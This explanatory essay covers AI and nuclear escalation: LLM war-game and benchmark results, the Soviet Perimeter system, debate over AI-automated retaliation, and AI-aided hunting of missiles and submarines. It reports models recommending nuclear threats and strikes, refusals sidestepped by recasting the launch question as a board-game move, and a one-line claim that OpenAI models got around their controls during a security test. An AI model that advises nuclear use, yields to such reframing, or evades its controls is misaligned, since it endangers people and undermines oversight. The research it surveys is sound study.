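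The escalation scenarios offered five options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes during a war, and some officials want to reply with a high-yield nuclear weapon. Gemini advised the United States to threaten to use nuclear weapons but not to use them, because a first strike might lead to an uncontrollable nuclear exchange.

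The next table gives the results for escalation. The answers missing from each row recommended conventional threats or force.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.75% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.65% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.93% | 72% |
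| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 0.98% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.74% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.89% | 37% |

On a simple average, the eight models recommended nuclear threats about 18 times as often as nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that recommends threats so readily could make them seem normal. A leader who follows this advice may not intend to fire, but he still accepts some of the risk that Schelling described.

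Even rare recommendations to use nuclear weapons could matter if staff consulted a model constantly. Gemini recommended nuclear use about once in 52 answers. Over 50 questions, that would give a 62 per cent chance of at least one such recommendation if the answers were independent, which they would not be, because a model's answer depends heavily on the situation. Officers could reject the advice, but someone looking for support for a nuclear strike might get it just by asking several times.

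The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for 11 per cent the same model recommended both no escalation and a nuclear option. Some of this variation was built into the test, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that adds randomness. But ordinary chatbots have some randomness too, and an officer who asks a question once won't see how much the answers vary. Gemini was by far the most consistent of the eight models, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

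The advice depended on which country was asking. Across all eight models, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use was about 10 per cent for the United States, 12 per cent for China, 17 per cent for Russia and 31 per cent for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because the countries' real policies differ and the answers sometimes mentioned those policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But if an American analyst asked a similar model what Russia was about to do, and the model relied on the same associations, it could present a Russian nuclear threat as more likely than an American one in the same position. The study did not test such predictions.

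Pressure had a smaller effect. When the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change.

### Why the same model gives such different answers

GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers to Jensen and colleagues but reached Payne's tactical level in every game with a deadline. Touchent (2026) found an even more extreme result in a third experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. Launching would destroy the opponent and win the game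 at once, and nobody could retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians or morality.

Three models appear in both this experiment and the benchmark. Touchent's figures are for English prompts, with 30 runs for each situation.

| Model | Nuclear use in the benchmark | Launches when losing | Launches when level | Launches when winning easily |
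|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | under 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.93% | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

The benchmark named real countries, gave no score and asked for a single recommendation, so the models had nothing to win. Payne's models had a rival to beat over many turns, and the rules rewarded escalation. Touchent removed the threat of retaliation. Across these studies, models chose nuclear weapons more often as the rewards for winning grew and the likely punishment shrank, which suggests that they mostly follow the incentives in the prompt. But the studies also differ in other ways, so a better test would change only the threat of retaliation.

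The two main studies also counted differently, which exaggerates the gap between their results. Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, while the benchmark's figures are shares of single answers and separate threats from use. On a more similar measure, the models were still more aggressive in Payne's games, where around four in ten of their choices were nuclear signals, threats or strikes, compared with 8 to 23 per cent of answers in the benchmark.

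If models do follow incentives in this way, their advice depends a good deal on how they assess the enemy's forces. An AI that wrongly calculated that the enemy could not retaliate might recommend a first strike even if its goals had not changed.

### Asking in Japanese, and other changes to the prompt

Touchent gave the models the same task in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, mainly to find out whether the language of the prompt matters. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning easily, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs but never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese runs. When it was losing and had no other way to win, it still launched in 90 per cent of Japanese runs.

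Two other Claude models also launched less often in Japanese, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro when it was winning easily. The remaining five models launched in most runs regardless of language. English did not always produce the most launches. When Gemini was winning easily, it launched in 53 per cent of runs in English and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese.

To find the cause, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to do all its reasoning in. With an English prompt, it launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. He concludes that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the prompt. But with an English prompt and no such instruction, the model had launched 40 per cent of the time, almost the same as when it reasoned in Japanese. So it may be at least as important that telling the model to analyse the problem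 thoroughly in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

In Japanese, the models often mentioned the moral consequences or the millions of lives at stake, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may have shaped these associations, but he had no access to the training data. Even in English, Claude Sonnet launched in only one of the 13 runs where it used moral language, compared with 11 of the 17 where it did not. Using moral language may have made the model less likely to launch, or the model may have used it to explain a decision it was already likely to make.

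Users can also make a model less aggressive on purpose. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the design of Rivera and colleagues with two changes that needed no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially throughout the game. They argue that calls to keep LLMs out of national-security work are therefore premature. But a careless or hawkish user could also make a model more aggressive, as Touchent did unintentionally when he asked for thorough reasoning in English.

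### Would a model do the same in a real crisis?

One common objection is that the models were only playing a part. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer, but all nine answered once he presented the decision as a move in a board game. Payne assigned characters to his models, and one of the two leaders was supposed to be unpredictable and very willing to take risks, so Gemini was partly playing its assigned character when it called its unpredictability a tool.

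Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is a good reason to doubt that the script created the differences between the models. But the script could still have affected the overall level of violence, because all the models were playing in the same sort of Cold War drama.

The objection is less comforting than it sounds. An LLM has only the text and data it receives, and a war plan, a training exercise and a real crisis can look very similar in that form. Officers also often work through a problem as a game. A model that would be cautious in a real crisis might therefore treat one as an exercise. Behaviour in a test can also have effects outside it, as OpenAI models showed in July 2026 when they got around their controls during a security test.

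Neither main study gave its scenarios to people, so we don't know whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. Other research suggests that would depend on who was playing. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that officials were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons in them. The public may be less reluctant. In a survey of Americans for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017), a majority approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to avoid heavy losses among American troops in a ground war.

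OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these experiments. The newer models might be more restrained, or they might be better at finding a winning strategy and more willing to follow it. Payne ran only 21 games, and he says they cannot establish all his findings with statistical confidence. His results and those of Jensen and colleagues are evidence of what LLMs can do under certain conditions, but they are poor forecasts of how often a particular military system would recommend a nuclear strike.

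### Do the models share the nuclear taboo?

Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not hold his models back. They mostly discussed tactical nuclear weapons as tools for pressuring the enemy, and they drew the line only at destroying cities. Jensen and colleagues consider the low rates of nuclear use they found consistent with the taboo, but they are troubled by how often the models recommended threats.

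The two conclusions are fairly close. Claude never chose all-out war in Payne's games, and GPT-5.2 tried to avoid population centres even when it used nuclear weapons. The models evidently have some aversion to mass killing, but they set it aside fairly easily when the prompt contains a strong enough reason. Their aversion is therefore weaker than the nuclear taboo that scholars describe in human leaders, which is supposed to hold even when a state would gain by breaking it.

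Payne offers two explanations. The first is that fear may be part of what restrains people, as it restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, and an LLM may feel no fear even if it can state the arguments against nuclear war. The models were also trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy in which tactical nuclear weapons are usable. The second is that the human taboo is weaker than it looks, because no leader since 1945 has faced a situation as desperate as some of these scenarios. If so, people in those situations might use nuclear weapons too.

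### The case for using LLMs to study escalation

Payne does not want LLMs to make nuclear decisions, but he thinks they could help researchers understand crises. There have been only a handful of nuclear crises, and experts have time for only a few war games. LLMs can play thousands. A researcher could simulate the same Taiwan crisis with and without a working hotline to see whether the hotline makes a difference, or look for situations in which an alliance's promises fail.

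For such a test to be useful, researchers would first have to compare the models with people, as Lamparth and colleagues did for one crisis. Otherwise a finding about hotlines might only reflect how GPT-5.2 behaves. They would also need to repeat each game many times with different wording and models, because a single run is weak evidence. Jensen and colleagues recommend much the same for any test of this kind.

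Planners could do harm if they relied on war-game results without checking the assumptions behind them. The KGB's VRYAN program gave Soviet leaders a precise figure whose accuracy depended on the assumption behind it. A war game in which LLMs used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time could impress officials in the same way, especially if nobody told them that the rules had rewarded escalation.

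## Would automating retaliation make war less likely?

If an LLM recommends a nuclear strike, a person still has to order it. A few strategists would automate the order too, at least for retaliation. They worry about decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts their communications before they can order a reply. If retaliation were automatic, an enemy would gain nothing by decapitation and would have less reason to start a war. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which followed fixed rules, came close to automatic retaliation.

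### The Soviet Dead Hand

Much of the public account of Perimeter, which some people called the Dead Hand, comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces whom the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed at length. Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) describes a system that lay nearly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis, and then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.

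If the sensors detected an attack, the system checked its communication links with the General Staff. If the links worked and no further signs of attack appeared for probably 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down, because somebody was presumably still alive to give orders. If the links were dead, it bypassed the usual chain of command and gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats this sequence and dates the system to 1985, while KPBS (2009) dates it to 1984.

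The officer in the bunker would have launched rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads, to broadcast the launch order to any surviving missiles. The Soviet Union tested the method on 13 November 1984. Smith recounts in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* that one missile took off from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan about forty minutes later.

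People therefore had two decisions to make, one before the attack and one after it, though there is some doubt about the second. In an earlier post, *the dead hand*, Smith (2009) mentions interviews suggesting that the system might have been able to launch the whole arsenal with no human involved. Most accounts, such as *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), do include the officer. But an officer who had felt the ground shake and lost contact with Moscow would have had little reason to refuse to launch, and no way to find out who had attacked.

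Little is known about Perimeter today. Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place in 2009 but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, later said it was working and that Russia had improved it. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

### A secret deterrent

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because Moscow has not yet announced it. The real Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, which Thompson thinks was partly because it feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system. But he also argues that the Soviets built it "to deter themselves", as quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).

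By one account, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which automated retaliation, reduced the pressure to launch on warning. Without it, a Soviet leader who saw missiles on a screen had to fire at once or risk dying before he could. Perimeter let him switch the system on and wait, because it would retaliate even if he were killed. If the alarm was false, as it was in 1983, no bombs would explode and the system would not retaliate.

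The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence that leaders thought this way. Most of it comes from Yarynich, who admired the system, and there is no known case of a Soviet leader using it to buy time. The Soviet armed forces were also learning to launch faster in the same years, which suggests they did not rely on Perimeter alone.

### The case for an American version

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States consider its own automated system, this one based on AI. They repeated the call in a second War on the Rocks article in March 2024.

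Their main argument is that new weapons will leave a president even less time than he has now. They quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection until very late, and an enemy could use them to destroy American command posts before a larger attack. If Russian or Chinese leaders came to believe that the president could not respond in time, deterrence would fail.

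Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. The AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and order the strike. Lowther and McGiffin point out that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would assess the threat and choose the response itself.

A more important difference is that Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, while the American system would act on a warning of incoming weapons. Perimeter could make it safer for a leader to wait. The American system would commit the president in advance to launching on warning, so a false alarm that he might have questioned could start a war.

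Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They discuss three alternatives: forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways; a policy of pre-emptive attack; and placing American missiles close enough to Russia and China to put their leaders under the same time pressure, in the hope of forcing arms control talks. They write that their primary concern is not which option America chooses. They also concede that AI often fails and that it cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go.

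### Is the president running out of time?

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the new Russian weapons change much less than Lowther and McGiffin think. Avangard, a glider launched on a missile, takes longer than an ordinary intercontinental missile on a long flight, so leaders would have more time, although they would not know exactly where it would land. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon could threaten ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but one that has existed since the Cold War.

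O'Brien is persuasive about Avangard and Poseidon but less so about cruise missiles, which can still be a serious danger even though they are not new. But even a successful strike on Washington would leave American submarines at sea, so the problem is getting a valid order to them. He lists cheaper ways of doing that, including mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. The United States could also copy Britain, where each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

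Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also used a human solution, giving some military commanders authority to launch in certain circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz note. A commander might use that authority wrongly, but he could also hesitate, telephone someone or notice that the facts made no sense.

### Errors, hackers and speed

In a crisis, an automated launch system would have to rely on the same unreliable data as warning software. O'Brien contrasts this with the game of Go, in which both players can always see every piece. In a war, the system might have to determine whether a silent radar was broken, jammed or destroyed. If its designers made it tolerate such losses, it might also fail to respond to a real attack.

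Even accurate sensors would not rule out a mistaken launch. If terrorists exploded a stolen nuclear weapon in Moscow while Perimeter was switched on, the sensors would correctly report a nuclear explosion, and the blast might well cut the General Staff's communications. Every known condition for a launch would then be met, although no state had attacked Russia.

Hackers could trigger a launch by an automated retaliation system or disable it just before a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) in which many players who had the chance to exploit a weakness in the other side's nuclear command did so. A state that relied on one automated system would give its enemies a very valuable target, and it might not discover a weakness until a war.

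Speed makes all these problems worse. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes before the market recovered. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down when a faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall, and two crews were unable to regain control and crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A human override could help with a nuclear system, but only until the missiles had left their silos. Allowing time for careful thought before that point would also use up the minutes that Lowther and McGiffin want to save.

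### Throwing away the steering wheel

So far, automation has served only for retaliation. A government could also use it to win a dispute that it had started itself.

If Russia seized part of Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that intervened, NATO might reason that Putin would back out at the last moment. Pakistan may have hoped that its nuclear weapons would deter India from responding in 1999, when it sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir. India fought back anyway, and the Pakistani forces withdrew.

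Automating retaliation might make the threat of it more credible. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling described how governments can similarly gain an advantage by giving up some control over events. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up much more control, since the computer will carry out the threat even when doing so has become suicidal.

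Automating retaliation can deter an adversary only if the adversary learns of it while it can still back down. It could also be catastrophic if both sides do it. If NATO had automated its own response, one mistaken launch by Russia's system could lead to a full nuclear exchange without any leader making a decision after the crisis began.

### An experiment with British MPs

Nobody has used an automated nuclear threat in a real crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British citizens and members of parliament (MPs). Their scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there.

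In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirms that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version it also confirms that the system is on. The participants estimated how likely Russia would be to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

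The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first study, a sentence stressed whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They dropped it from the other two, which made the test harder by weakening the contrast between the versions. Members of the public each read only one version of the threat, but there were so few MPs that each read both, in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
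|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Effect of automation on the estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | up 12.3 points | up | no significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Effect on support for crossing the line | down | no significant change | down about 9 points |
| Effect on the estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | up more than 13 points | up | no significant change |

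In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, so the threat left many people undeterred. Automation also did not significantly increase people's general fear of Russia or their support for military spending, so it may have fewer drawbacks for the threatening state than the researchers had expected.

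The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The study does not show which explanation is right, and a nine-point difference among 117 MPs is only about ten or eleven people.

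The result about accidents weakens the case that automation is useful for blackmail. In the first study, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about the same amount whether NATO crossed the line or not, so it gave someone who cared only about avoiding a nuclear explosion hardly any more reason to obey. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might still encourage people to back down. That makes sense if Putin would switch the system off once he had Estonia, but if he left it on, NATO would still face the risk of an accident after giving up an ally.

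### Bluffing, and switching it off

The participants knew that the system was real because it was a premise of the scenario. A real government would have to decide whether to believe an enemy who had a reason to lie. If automated threats work, a leader can get the benefit without the danger by announcing a system that he has never built or turned on.

In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) discuss why a claim to have automated retaliation would be hard to believe. Most leaders dislike giving up control, and no state would publish the software for its enemies to study. But they think the claim could be believable if the leader was losing a war or was known to distrust his generals. Spies and intercepted messages might also support it. They argue that a threat can work even if the other side is not certain that the system exists. That is plausible,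 but their experiment did not test it, since every participant read that intelligence had confirmed the order.

A demonstration would help only a little. The 1984 test could have shown a foreign observer that one Soviet missile was able to launch another by radio, but not whether the system would be on during the next crisis or whether an officer had to approve the launch.

It is just as hard to prove that a system is off. A threat is effective only if the other side expects to be safe after giving in, so Putin would have to convince NATO first that the computer was in charge and later that it no longer was. Inspectors could watch someone turn off a computer, but a copy of the software might be running in another bunker. And if Putin can turn the system off at any time, he has not really given up control, so NATO could refuse to give in and wait for him to turn it off.

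### When automation would deter, and what it would cost

Automation has the best chance of preventing war if it responds only to something an enemy would do in a nuclear attack. Perimeter came fairly close to meeting this condition, because it required nuclear explosions and the loss of communications. An enemy who did not intend to attack could easily avoid setting it off. In the Estonian scenario, by contrast, the trigger is a conventional operation that NATO has promised to carry out, and a radar could mistake an airliner or a training flight for it.

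For automated retaliation to make war less likely, the enemy would also have to know about the system, and the state would have to need it. The United States has little need for one, because its submarines can wait before retaliating and it has other ways to send a launch order. China might need one more, because it has fewer weapons and tight central control. The Modern War Institute at West Point finds no evidence that Beijing has authorised commanders to launch if its leaders are killed. A government unwilling to give its generals that power might prefer a machine, although it could instead protect its leaders and communications better.

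Against any gain in deterrence, a government has to set the risk of a mistaken launch. Let *d* be the amount by which automation lowers the yearly chance of a nuclear attack, and *a* the yearly chance that the system launches when there has been none. Automation makes nuclear war less likely only if

*d* > *a*.

If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year and automation would halve it, the system would have to make fewer than one mistaken launch in 2,000 years to make war less likely overall. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from experience alone, engineers would have to run it for about 6,000 years without a failure. They could simulate thousands of crises instead, but only crises they had thought of. Switching the system on only in a crisis would shorten the time at risk, but it would be running when false alarms are most dangerous.

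If an officer had to approve each launch and stopped nine out of ten mistaken ones, the system could make an error as often as every 200 years and still meet the same standard. If he also refused to fire after one real attack in ten, an attacker would still face a 90 per cent chance of losing his cities, which should deter him almost as well as certainty. Automation bias would probably make the officer less reliable than this, but a defensive system can still work with some doubt about whether he will obey. A leader who wanted to use automation for blackmail would have to remove the officer, because the threat depends on nobody being able to refuse.

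## Could AI let one side find and destroy the other's weapons?

A government that is confident its weapons would survive an attack has little reason to automate retaliation, and it can wait when a warning might be false. AI could take away that confidence by helping an enemy find the weapons, even if AI played no part in a launch order.

States protect their nuclear weapons by burying them in reinforced silos, hiding them and moving them around. An attacker who wanted to escape retaliation would have to destroy nearly all of them, stop the order to fire from reaching the rest, or shoot down whatever the victim launched. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed these options in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. They expect AI to help an attacker with parts of each task but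 doubt it will make anyone confident enough to attack.

### Silos and accuracy

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press made the best-known argument that the old protections are failing. According to King's College London's summary of a lecture by Lieber, they argue that more accurate weapons have made silos easier to destroy, and that better remote sensing (observation from satellites, aircraft and other distant sensors) has made hidden weapons easier to find.

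Small gains in accuracy greatly increase a warhead's chance of destroying a silo. Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within 200 metres and has a 50 per cent chance of landing that close. If engineers halve its typical miss distance, its chance of destroying the silo rises to 94 per cent. Lieber and Press calculated that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance by 2017.

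Engineers developed most of the ability to find and destroy missile silos without AI, and AI has little to add because silos don't move. Silos still have some value to their owner, because an attacker has to use at least one warhead on each and the owner may fire the missiles before those warheads land. AI matters more for weapons whose location the attacker doesn't know.

### Launchers on the road

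Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large lorries, which hide in tunnels, under bridges or under netting, and move at night or under cloud. Winter-Levy says the United States has no such lorries because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their highways.

Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals probably already give the United States more data than its analysts can process. Image-recognition software could pick out likely launchers much faster than they can. The attacker would then have to hit each launcher before it got away. In most unclassified models, according to Winter-Levy, the attacker does this by bombarding the area around the launcher with nuclear warheads, so the size of that area is crucial.

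The area where a mobile launcher could be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. If analysts take 30 minutes to find a launcher in a picture and a missile takes another 30 to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI finds it at once, the area shrinks to about 1,250 square kilometres. With warheads that destroy any launcher within three kilometres, the attacker would need around 180 in the first case and 45 in the second. Launchers keep mostly to roads, which would lower both warhead counts.

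In this example, AI would cut the number of warheads needed to destroy each launcher by three-quarters, but the United States would still use up its roughly 1,700 deployed warheads on fewer than 40 launchers. The defender could also cancel the gain by driving its launchers twice as fast. To do much better, the attacker would have to track the launcher while the missile was in flight and correct the missile's aim, or fire from much closer.

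Continuous tracking would therefore matter most. Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reports that a Chinese radar satellite 35,800 kilometres up became the first of its kind to follow a moving ship, an oil tanker in the South China Sea. Three such satellites might watch valuable targets around the world day and night, in any weather. But the tanker was about 340 metres long and on open water. A missile launcher would probably be harder to follow, because it is some 20 metres long and shares the road with other lorries.

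The technical studies are mostly reassuring about launchers. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently if China took countermeasures, but he did not think the missiles were certain to survive against such a large American arsenal. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, modelled several kinds of sensor working together, including space-based radar. He found that crews can easily keep mobile missiles safe today by operating them sensibly, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. He argues that more pessimistic scholars tacitly assume crews will operate them badly.

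FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), one of the more pessimistic works, concludes that the United States and others are increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces. That ability can grow for years and still fail against a competent opponent.

Specialists also disagree about whether AI has enough pictures of launchers to learn to recognise them. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, whose argument War on the Rocks summarises, point out that there are few pictures of launchers and a great many of commercial lorries that look similar. Winter-Levy thinks states probably have plenty of pictures, partly because China parades its launchers through Beijing. But a launcher on parade is clean and in plain view, unlike one under a net in a forest. Even good software would produce many false alarms. If it scanned 100 launchers and a million lorries, found 95 of the launchers and mistook one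 lorry in a thousand for a launcher, it would report 95 launchers and 1,000 lorries.

The best recent evidence from a real war comes from Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes how Israel combined intelligence, covert operations and conventional forces to reduce Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. Israel did this without nuclear weapons, which should worry any state with mobile missiles. But Iran still fired some 500 missiles at Israel in 12 days. If a nuclear power retaliated on that scale with nuclear warheads, the attacker would be devastated.

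### Submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than missiles carried on lorries. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern missile submarines make very little noise. In 2009 a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI might help find submarines by combining faint traces from thousands of sensors. Besides making sound, a submarine slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field and leaves a wake that can sometimes reach the surface, where a radar satellite might detect it. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could carry some of the sensors and follow a submarine once they found it.

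In *Undersea nuclear forces*, perhaps the most thorough recent public assessment, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for the next 20 years and beyond. A submarine's magnetic disturbance is too weak to detect from far away, and he knows of no evidence that satellites can reliably find a deep, slow submarine by its wake in the open ocean.

Better software cannot get rid of false alarms either. A search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms an hour. Engineers can make the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more real submarines.

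Stefanick also works through a hunt in which ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in about three million square kilometres of sea. He generously assumes that each hunter detects everything within ten kilometres and never has a false alarm. At 15 kilometres an hour, a speed chosen for illustration, the ten would need about six weeks to sweep an area that size. But the missile submarines can move into water already searched, so he uses the standard formula for random search. It gives a 63 per cent chance of having detected a given submarine by then, and only a 10 per cent chance of having detected all five. Hunting in both the Russian and the Chinese zones would occupy 20 of the roughly 50 American attack submarines during a war.

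Underwater drones don't solve the problem of tracking missile submarines. Their batteries run down, so another drone would have to take over the chase, and a drone can signal for a replacement only over a short distance without revealing itself. If that distance were ten kilometres, which Stefanick considers generous, covering ten million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones. The defender needs far fewer, because it can use drones, mines and fixed sensors close to home to catch or mislead the drones following its submarines. He therefore thinks the new technology will protect missile submarines more than it threatens them.

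Winter-Levy's assessment depends on public information, and navies keep their best methods secret. Outsiders have underestimated submarine tracking before. He cites historical research showing that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better between the 1960s and the 1980s than most people realise, although never well enough to destroy them all at once.

### Missile defence

A missile defence has to detect the launch, predict each missile's path and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, all in less than 30 minutes. AI could improve the predictions and help distinguish warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn the difference partly from the enemy's missile tests, which the enemy could falsify to mislead it.

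If China had 31 warheads left after an attack and released ten decoys with each, the defender would face 341 objects. Software that recognised nine out of ten decoys would cut the number of targets to about 60. But if it also mistook one warhead in ten for a decoy, about three warheads would get through because the defender would not fire at them.

A missile defence can look like part of a first strike, whatever its builders intend, because a mediocre defence is far more useful to the side that attacks first. If China could fire all 620 of its warheads at a defence that stopped 90 per cent of them, 62 would get through. If an American first strike had already destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads, only about three would.

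Donald Trump ordered a new American missile shield, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that the plan to put interceptors in orbit would require between several thousand and tens of thousands of them and initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The satellites would also fall out of orbit and need replacing. Stein and colleagues think Russia and China could easily defeat the system, but still expect both to respond in destabilising ways. AI might make each interceptor more capable, but it would not stop Russia or China from building more decoys, which generally cost less than interceptors.

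### How good would an attack have to be?

Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid case that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. This is a serious gap in any claim that nuclear weapons in general are becoming vulnerable, but it does little to reassure China about its own weapons. Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI could make the battlefield more confusing instead of more transparent, because it can help one side deceive as well as help the other search.

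Deception can be very cheap. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and an army can build vehicles that look and move like launchers. If the army adds 400 convincing decoys to 100 real launchers, an attacker needs five times as many warheads to target them all.

The attacker also has to succeed almost everywhere at once. Imagine 100 launchers, each with the same independent chance of being destroyed:

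| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In practice the failures would not be independent, because one good trick could fool the software about dozens of launchers. Nobody could discover this beforehand by rehearsing against the real launchers. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe a claim that an AI knew with complete certainty where every Chinese nuclear weapon was.

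Cyberattacks on the enemy's command system are the hardest part to judge. Winter-Levy thinks AI might help an attacker delay the order to retaliate and so gain time to destroy more weapons. But the attacker would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and the victim might notice the intrusion. The attacker would also have to test its software on a model of a system whose details are secret.

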